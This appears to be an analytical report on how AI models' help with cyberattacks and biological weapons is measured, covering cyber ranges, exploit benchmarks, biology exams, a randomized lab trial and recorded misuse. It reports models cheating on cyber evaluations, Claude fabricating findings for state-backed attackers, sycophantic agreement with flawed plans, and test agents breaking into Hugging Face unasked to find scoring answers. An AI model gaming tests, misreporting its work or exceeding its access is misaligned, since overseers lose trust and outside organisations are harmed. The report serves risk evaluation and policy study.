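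An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a step. For example, an intruder might get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If two independent routes have chances p and q of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). With an illustrative chance of 0.3 for each, the step succeeds 51% of the time.

Anterola and colleagues apply this to two of the physical steps in a biological attack, and warn that treating each as a single hurdle understates the risk. If the last two physical steps in the invented example each had two independent routes with a 0.1 chance of success, each step's chance would rise to 0.19. The ceiling on the whole attack's chance of success would rise from 0.002 to about 0.007, which is still small but more than three times as high, without any change in the model. The gain would be smaller if both routes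 tended to fail for the same reason, such as poor laboratory technique.

### Where the chain model goes wrong

People can easily misuse the formula by multiplying average chances for a mixed group of attackers. Suppose an attack has three steps, and 90% of attackers are novices with a 0.1 chance at each step, while 10% are experts with a 0.8 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.17, and cubing that gives 0.005. The true success rate across the group is 0.052, over ten times higher, because experts who pass one step are likely to pass the next. In their biological model, Anterola and colleagues guard against this error by making each step's chance depend on the type of attacker and on the earlier steps. They say it is debatable whether experts' estimates would fully capture how the steps depend on one another. Their cyber model does not adjust each step's chance for the type of attacker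 or account for correlation between steps.

How much a model helps also depends on the type of attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that lone actors mostly gain information and still struggle with the physical work, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into real capacity. Suppose a well-equipped group has invented success rates of 0.8 and 0.7 at the informational steps and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 at the physical ones. Perfect information raises its overall chance of success from 0.14 to 0.25. That is less than double, compared with the 17-fold gain in the earlier example, but it adds 11 percentage points instead of 0.2. Evaluators who looked only for large relative uplift would therefore focus on the wrong group.

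Estimates are much weaker for biology than for cyberattacks. Researchers can check cyber estimates against breach reports and tests on simulated networks, although the margins remain wide. Anterola and colleagues give an illustrative chance of 0.084 for one kind of attack on a company, and varying just two of its steps moves the result between about 0.05 and 0.12. For biology, most tests measure the informational steps, and the paper identifies no test that measures the last physical step. Experts therefore have to make estimates without observed outcomes to correct them against.

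Physical steps can also become easier, for instance through laboratory automation. If the chance of success at each of the three physical steps in the original biological example rose to 0.5, perfecting the informational steps would raise the chance of the whole attack succeeding from 0.0075 to 0.125. The relative gain would still be 17-fold, but the absolute gain would be more than 60 times as large as before, making the same advice from the same model far more dangerous. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the protection from physical steps as temporary and say it needs to be measured repeatedly.

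## How much of a cyberattack can models carry out in tests?

On a cyber range, researchers can observe much of a cyberattack's chain of steps directly.

### How a cyber range works

UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. AISI's experts planted flaws that an attacker has to work through in order. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. TechInformed notes that the testers give the model access to the network at the start, so the range does not test whether the model could get in from outside.

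AISI allows each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This budget includes the model's reasoning and everything it rereads. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no feedback on partial progress.

The number of completed steps is a rough measure of ability. Most steps depend on earlier ones, so a model that gets stuck on one step may never reach later steps it could have completed. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so AISI drew no conclusion about whether the model could attack the industrial part.

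### From GPT-4o to complete attacks

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports the first complete attack on The Last Ones. The table also includes earlier and later results.

| Model | Result on The Last Ones | Largest budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (early 2025) | No complete attack in 10 attempts each | 10 million tokens |
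| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 steps on average, no complete attack | 100 million |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | About 11 steps on average, no complete attack | 100 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 steps on average, no complete attack | 100 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 22 steps on average, 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts | 100 million |
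| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 2 complete attacks in 10 attempts, which AISI later gave as 3 in 10 | 100 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | 6 complete attacks in 10 attempts | 100 million |
| Leading US models (July 2026) | 28.5 steps on average; the strongest completed 6 or 7 attacks in 10 attempts | 100 million |

The average in the last row comes from a 2026 joint assessment by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder reported that four publicly available models with private parameters had completed the attack by then. The testers switched off the safeguards these models have in public use, so the results measure the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

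GPT-4o had a budget of only 10 million tokens, which makes its failure less informative. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million, so even Mythos Preview would probably have failed with GPT-4o's budget. The comparison is fairer among models with the same 100-million-token limit, where the average rose from 11 steps for a model from November 2025 to 28.5 for the leading models of July 2026.

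The two results for Mythos Preview come from different checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports on the newer one, which also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues confirm that AISI tested two checkpoints, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic's partners received the newer one. A developer can improve a model considerably without announcing a new one, so the model's name alone doesn't identify which version was tested.

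Ten attempts at The Last Ones are also too few to establish that the newer checkpoint was better. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete 3 or fewer of 10 attempts about 27% of the time, and 6 or more about 26% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

Sources differ by one attempt on GPT-5.5's result. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both give 2 of 10, following AISI's first announcement. AISI's May post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The later figure is better to use because AISI published it itself, but the choice doesn't affect any important conclusion.

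By November 2026 the leading models had moved beyond this range. That month GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times on AISI's harder network, only seven months after the first complete attack on The Last Ones.

### How quickly the length of tasks is growing

AISI's trend analysis of that period includes only two ranges, too few to calculate a rate of progress. AISI instead uses a larger set of self-contained tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single system. Digital Watch counts 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, and estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

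In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

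The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 when any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests on software engineering, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking. But AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can no longer show where the model starts to fail.

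Small differences between models' scores on these tasks mean little. Digital Watch reports average success rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, but AISI's April post gave Mythos Preview 73%, which would put it ahead. Slightly older or weaker models scored clearly lower, with GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%.

The doubling time also depends on how much computing the testers allow. AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over time. When it raised the cap to 50 million, the horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend for models released over the previous year became about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. AISI had to extrapolate the 14-hour figure because no task in the set is that long.

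These doubling times describe growth in the length of isolated hacking tasks that models can complete. They don't measure how quickly attacks on real networks are becoming more successful, and AISI says they can't be used to predict when AI will reach a particular capability threshold. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors. Even within the task sets that AISI analysed, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

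### The tests behind Astra's Critical designation

For its Critical designation, OpenAI mostly tested whether Astra could find and exploit flaws in real software, because its definition of Critical concerns real, hardened systems (those with extra protections against attack). It did not base the designation on a simulated company network.

Some tests started from flaws that were already public. On ExploitBench, which contains 41 such flaws in the part of a browser that runs JavaScript, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI warns that the model may have seen these flaws in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different old flaw from memory. This counted as a full success, although it is much weaker evidence that Astra could break into software it had never seen.

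OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed, which it could not have memorized.

Two other tests reduced the same problem. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out how programs function without seeing their source code, and the test's designers wrote the 19 underlying programs privately. Given four attempts at each of 262 challenges, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench has 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software in the company's own systems, and the software's makers knew about only one of the flaws. Astra broke 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

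The expert-led assessments come closest to the definition. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

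This is strong evidence about two targets, but extending the conclusion to the "many" in OpenAI's definition requires evidence from the other tests.

### What outsiders checked

Irregular ran its own tests on Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. These tests independently check the model's general ability, but they did not repeat OpenAI's browser and operating-system experiments. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of challenges. The most relevant is FrontierCyber, which uses current commercial software and devices. Irregular plants no flaws in them, so the model may have to find a previously unknown one.

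| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite (7 challenges) | None solved | None solved |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks in evading detection, average success | 51% | 52% |

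Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser and an up-to-date mobile phone, which supports OpenAI's claim that the ability extends beyond two targets. But in Irregular's browser test, the testers had switched off a protection that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so the attack alone would not have taken over a normally configured machine. OpenAI reports that Astra got past this kind of protection in OpenAI's own browser test, but Irregular's tests did not repeat this stronger result.

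Neither Astra nor the later GPT-6.2 Astra defeated any of Irregular's fully hardened targets. This may not contradict OpenAI's account, because the two sets of tests don't share a definition of "hardened". A fully updated browser is hardened compared with most software, but Irregular's most difficult targets may have even stronger protections. OpenAI's broader reading of the word is reasonable because such a browser runs on a very large number of computers, but the wording of the definition doesn't settle which reading is correct.

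The public benchmarks are easier for outsiders to repeat, since anyone with suitable access to the model could run them, but the scores still depend on the grading. OpenAI found that the public grader for one set of 183 browser flaws often could not identify a flaw's cause accurately, so it added an AI agent to check the answers. On another set, with 869 challenges, a success counts only if an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. Such checks are necessary because a success through cheating may reveal a flaw in the test instead of skill at the task. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

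### Do range results overstate the danger?

AISI acknowledges that its ranges are easier than many real networks. Nobody watches for intruders or responds to them, much of the usual defensive software is missing, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's first results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether a well-defended network would stop the model.

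But the tests also limit what models can do. UK AISI runs the models with only simple software, and a determined attacker could build something better or spend more on each attempt. When AISI and Irregular raised the budgets on their smaller tasks, newer models gained the most, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only with the larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they compared on such tasks were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens.

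On The Last Ones, three of the five models compared were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemingly because it reached the limit of its ability early, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint probably because it was already completing most of the steps. AISI had expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and its earlier checkpoint was still improving at that point. A low score is therefore best treated as a lower bound, because a larger token budget could raise it, though a larger budget will not raise every model's score.

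A model that succeeds through thousands of attempts on a test range without defenders might do badly on a monitored network, even with an unlimited computing budget, because each additional action is another chance to be noticed. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 0.1% chance of noticing each action. An attacker who needs 100 actions stays unnoticed about 90% of the time. With 1,000 actions this falls to 37%, and with 5,000 to less than 1%.

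Irregular's results give some support to this concern. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and carrying out long attacks, but hardly any better at evading detection. This is one comparison of two models on short tasks, so it is weak evidence that evasion will keep lagging behind.

An attacker can avoid part of the problem by working on a private copy first, as Astra did for 41 hours with the browser, and using only the finished attack on the real system. More computing power then helps the attacker get through the first barrier, even on a well-watched network, but the attacker would still have to move around inside without being caught.

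Claims about "hardened real systems" therefore involve two abilities. OpenAI's and Irregular's tests are good evidence that Astra can defeat strong protections in some real software. The Last Ones is good evidence that models can link many steps on a weakly defended network. Neither result shows that a model can do both at once while skilled people try to stop it, which a long attack on a well-run bank or power company would usually require.

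AISI plans to add monitoring and live responses to its ranges. RAND also wants such tests, but warns that they are much more complex and expensive to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that fails against an excellent security team might still succeed against an average company, so testers would have to try it against defenders of varying skill before they could say which real networks were safe.

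## How much do models help people with dangerous biology?

On a cyber range, researchers can let a model attempt most of an attack. They can't run a comparable test for biological weapons, because making parts of a weapon to measure a model's help would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out. Instead, they test people and models on exam questions, written plans and laboratory work with harmless material. So far, models have helped much more with the questions and plans than with the laboratory work.

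### Exams about laboratory problems

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to solve practical problems in virology experiments. About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Hindustan Times reports that the newest models of early 2026 scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. In November, SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on virology questions, which suggests that scores are still rising, but slowly.

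The scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one. If every question had five statements and people judged each one independently, someone who was right about 75% of the statements would score 24%, and someone right about 90% would score 59%. A moderate improvement in knowledge can therefore more than double the score. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

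Scores from different versions of the test are hard to compare. Hindustan Times lists 322 questions, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a new AI model, lists 279. Beam's developers left out the 172 that require interpreting images and used the other 107. A text-only score can miss a weakness in reading images, which matters because much laboratory evidence is visual. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

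### What novices gain on a computer

A model's exam score doesn't show what a person could do with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

| Test | Average score with the internet only | Average score with models as well |
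|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A coding task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with models also beat the experts, who had no models, on the first two tests, where the experts scored 22.2% and 31.0%. But on a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%.

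Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times as accurate overall with models, but they also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about a 3.4-fold increase. The 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The paper labels the interval around that figure (2.63 to 6.87) as an odds ratio, and a rise from 5% to 17% multiplies the odds by about 3.9, which is close to 4.16 given rounding.

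The internet-only group's 5.1% on the virology test is close to what guessing could produce. A question with four statements has 16 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time, and much less often on questions with more statements. Most of the novices' score with models therefore probably came from the models. Novices using models also often did worse than a model alone. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice their score. Many participants checked the models' answers, but they may have rejected correct advice because they could not recognize it.

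The exam results come from only ten participants, all from outside science and engineering, who answered multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between working with and without models. This design controls for differences in ability, and each person answered many questions, but ten people cannot represent everyone who might misuse a model. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds, and each usually did a single coding or long-form task.

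Long-Form Virology is the exception in the table. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the published paper the task was based on, and they suspect that this made the models less useful. If they are right, part of the models' advantage on the other tests came from finding and combining published information. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

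Refusals were otherwise a small obstacle. Nearly 90% of participants who had models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure is based on what participants wrote. The tasks also excluded the most openly hazardous requests, so the same people might have had more trouble with safeguards if they had been planning an attack.

### Plans that would not work

Written plans are closer to what an attacker would need. In an early trial that RAND published in January 2024, people planned a biological attack with or without a model, and the plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. The average score was slightly lower with one model than with the internet alone, and slightly higher with another. Participants used public versions, which often refused to help. The same month, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, and gave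 the experts a version that refused less. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest. The UK's AISI later found that people using a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. How much this raises the success rate depends on how many people could write one with the internet alone. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 10% success rate to 34%, and a 50% success rate to 82%.

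Anthropic has tested both novices and experts. In its novice trials, people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a Claude 4 model did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that this helped lead Anthropic to apply its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They also say such trials had very few participants, for example 8 to 10.

In a later trial, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a difficult written task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Experts scored 0.64 out of 1 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 without a model, a factor of 1.7. Even a perfect model can't multiply a score of 0.37 by more than 2.7, so the lower factor doesn't mean that Mythos Preview was less useful. Multipliers from Anthropic's trials can be compared only if the participants, task and scoring were the same.

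A model might also double a plan's score while leaving its chance of success at zero. Hindustan Times reports that every protocol experts wrote with Mythos or Opus contained critical errors that would have made it fail in a real experiment. It also reports that Anthropic's evaluators found the models too agreeable, often enthusiastically developing an expert's unworkable idea instead of suggesting another. Mythos 5.2's low feasibility grades in November suggest that useful help from a model still doesn't ensure a workable plan.

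Still, a plan with several errors could be closer to success than one with dozens, especially if its author can test and correct it. Written trials end before anyone tests or corrects the plans.

### The randomized laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest public evidence about physical work. The trial had 153 participants, 39 four-hour sessions and a preregistered main measure of success. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short.

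The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related science. Nobody had more than two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory methods. Before being assigned to a group, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models.

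The participants attempted five harmless tasks that stood in for parts of producing a virus. Three were the core tasks. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and stated the goals, but gave no instructions for reaching them. Participants had to work out which materials to use, including from a list that contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

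Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that models made people do worse, but the numbers are also so small that it's hard to rule out that models helped, as the intervals in the table show. The last two rows come from a later analysis that combined data from all five tasks.

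| What the researchers compared | Success with models divided by success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing all three core tasks, estimated from the combined data | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Completing a typical task of this kind, estimated from the combined data | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The trial's main comparison is a weak basis for policy because different outcomes for just four people could have reversed it. If two more people with models had finished and two fewer without them, the counts would have been six and three. The success rate with models would then have been about twice the rate without them, instead of about four-fifths of it.

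The trial had so few completions because the work was harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, or roughly 31 and 14 people, a difference that would have been easy to see. At the success rate they observed without models, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

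Specialists had also expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report that the respondents predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without. The respondents overestimated novices in both groups and expected models to more than double the completion rate. Many of them may have given exam scores too much weight, although the trial was too small to show that models had no effect.

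### Reading the estimate of 1.4

Hong and colleagues got their estimate of about 1.4 by using the results from each task to help estimate the effects on the others. This makes better use of scarce data, but it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. They also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Their model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little on a typical task, which most people would not treat as proof.

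The estimate of 1.42 describes a typical task in a hypothetical new sample of people, not a fixed gain that repeats at every step. Multiplying it across the three core tasks, as in the chain of steps described earlier, would give a factor of about 2.9. The study's own estimate for completing all three is only 1.32, and its interval goes down to 0.69.

At the upper end, a factor of 2.62 would raise the observed internet-only completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, so more than four in five novices would still fail. But if many people tried, about 11 more successes per 100 would be a large increase. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into capable laboratory workers in eight weeks, but it can't show that the models' help was too small to matter.

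Some of the more detailed results favour the models. In one core task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, which was statistically significant (P = 0.02). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates was wider and also significant. But excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and the researchers tested several outcomes, so these results are weaker evidence than a significant result on the main measure would have been.

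People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked within four of the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches a late stage has usually passed the earlier ones. Still, a small benefit could produce this pattern in a trial too short for most people to finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that did not reach statistical significance.

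The laboratory conditions could have made the results overstate or understate the real danger. Active Site simplified some tasks and provided the building, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. A real attacker would also have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But participants could not study or consult a model outside their sessions, and some hardly used the models. A motivated attacker would probably put in more effort.

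### Bad advice, or clumsy hands?

The low completion rate has two possible explanations. Novices may have failed mainly because they lacked manual and observational skills, in which case a better chatbot might not help them much. Or they may have failed because the models gave them bad advice, a problem that better models could remove quickly.

Joe Torres, who led the trial with Luca Righetti, told Hindustan Times that models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) looked more closely at the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the group with models. It focused on a core task in which participants had to make some decisions on a computer before starting the physical work.

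Sixty people in this group got far enough to request materials. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right materials in their final attempt, and only 29 of those also chose a suitable method. The original analysis had made practical skill seem like the main barrier, because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials and only 12 of them completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones.

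The 12 successes are 21% of the original 56 but 41% of these 29. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 (about two-thirds) had a plan that could not have worked. If all 60 had planned correctly and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12.

That calculation probably attributes too much of the failure to the models. People who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench, so those who planned badly might have succeeded less often even with the right plan. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how many of them would have failed anyway, and present 41% as an upper estimate. Their finding also covers only one of the three tasks in the core sequence. But it undermines the assumption that failures in a laboratory must be caused by poor laboratory skill.

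The researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The older models were also much worse at answering badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. This is a reason to expect current models to have a larger effect, though a correct answer in a later test does not show that a novice would understand, trust and follow it.

The age of the models is a serious limitation of Active Site's trial. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived only in the last few weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. According to Hindustan Times, developers released four more leading models with better biological abilities before Active Site published its results. Models improved greatly at simulated cyberattacks within eight months. Their ability to help with laboratory work may be improving more slowly, but a trial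 of mid-2025 models can't establish that.

Newer models need to interpret messy results well. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a test of this skill, introduced on 6 November 2026. Its 100 tasks use raw data from ordinary laboratory work, including failed experiments and ambiguous images, whereas earlier tests often used the clean images that scientists select for publication. The new test is closer to the troubleshooting that a novice would want from a model, but the model is still given the data, and the test does not measure whether a person can act on its answer.

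Active Site has scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. To be more informative than the first, it would need more participants, more time or tasks that more people can finish. Better models alone would not solve the statistical problem if nearly everyone still failed.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, argue that models can convey the tacit knowledge that laboratory work depends on. If they are right, one of the main reasons to expect biological misuse to come later than cyberattacks would be much weaker.

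Olvera takes the opposite view in *Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that people learn delicate laboratory work through hands-on mentoring and need muscle memory and trained senses as well as information. A model can describe how something should look or feel, but the learner still has to connect the description with the thing in front of them. Someone who looked only at the quality of a model's explanations could easily overestimate how much of this it had taught.

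The trial gives each side some support. The researchers had expected one core task to be difficult because it relied on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet 55.3% of the novices who had neither AI nor a mentor completed it. Tacit knowledge was evidently less of a barrier to this task than they had thought. The other two core tasks proved harder than expected, though the closer look at the notebooks suggests one was hard partly because people had the wrong plan.

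Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. This suggests that people can learn some practical skills by watching, which fits Revill and Jefferson's (2023) argument that information technology has made tacit knowledge somewhat less of a barrier. But it is a poor argument for large uplift from models. If a video already teaches the skill, novices are more capable than people feared, with or without AI, and the model adds less. Still, as Righetti warned when speaking to Hindustan Times, it matters that any of these novices succeeded, whichever group they were in.

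How people used the models also leaves the question open. Those who used them more did not do better on the task that most people completed, but this is weak evidence because people who were struggling may have asked for more help. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. Either the models could offer little practical help, or novices did not know how to get it. If poor use was the cause, simpler tools or better training might increase uplift even without a more capable model.

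Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. This was a good description of what happened in 2025. It becomes less reassuring as models make fewer mistakes, because a novice who follows advice blindly goes wrong only when the advice is wrong. But even an accurate model can give bad advice if the novice misreports what they observed.

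Even an attacker with the necessary tacit knowledge would need facilities, equipment and materials, as Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. Similarly, a bioengineering researcher writes in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks but do not let people manufacture viruses without access to the biological supply chain.

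The supply argument seems stronger than the argument from tacit knowledge, since an explanation can't replace a missing material. Neither the exams nor the laboratory trial measured how hard it is to get materials. Active Site supplied everything, so the trial can't show whether models would help people obtain them. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that the operational side of weapons development is less well understood than the laboratory side. Models are already good at some kinds of logistics, so tests limited to laboratory questions could miss part of their effect.

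Much of the dispute is about novices, who may be the wrong people to study. Someone with an advanced degree already has many of the practical skills, can spot some bad advice and knows what to ask. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Hindustan Times that models might therefore help such people more than novices. OpenAI's 2024 trial gave weak evidence for this, and Anthropic's expert trials found clear gains on written tasks. But no published randomized trial has compared experts with and without models in a wet lab, and Torres says researchers do not yet know whether experienced biologists or people skilled at using AI would benefit most.

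A trial with experts doing harmless work would still not show how much models help people make a weapon. Public experiments have not tested whether models can help people make real pathogens or sustain production long enough to make a weapon at scale. Real pathogens may be harder to handle than the benign material in Active Site's laboratory. Hindustan Times suggests that filling these gaps in the evidence would probably require government involvement and delicate international coordination.

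## What misuse and harm has been recorded outside tests?

By late November 2026, spies, criminals and activists had used AI models in many documented cyberattacks, and AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers without being asked to. Nobody had publicly documented a biological attack that AI made possible. Cyber therefore came first, if "first" means first to do harm. It is much harder to tell how far behind biology is, because cyberattacks happen constantly and often leave traces, while biological attacks are so rare that a few years without one prove little.

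### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known early case. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work.

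That percentage measures the amount of work, which can differ a lot from its importance. If a person makes five decisions and a model runs 500 commands, the model has done 99% of the work by count, but the attack might still fail without the person's decisions.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would have let other defenders check it. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group questioned how attackers could get such reliable work from a model that often frustrates other users. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting login details that did not work. The company's next major report, in September 2026, listed technical traces for several groups, so outsiders can check at least some of the newer cases.

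### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, during internal cyber tests, OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. No person directed the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the agents had been looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded a month later that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, and that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

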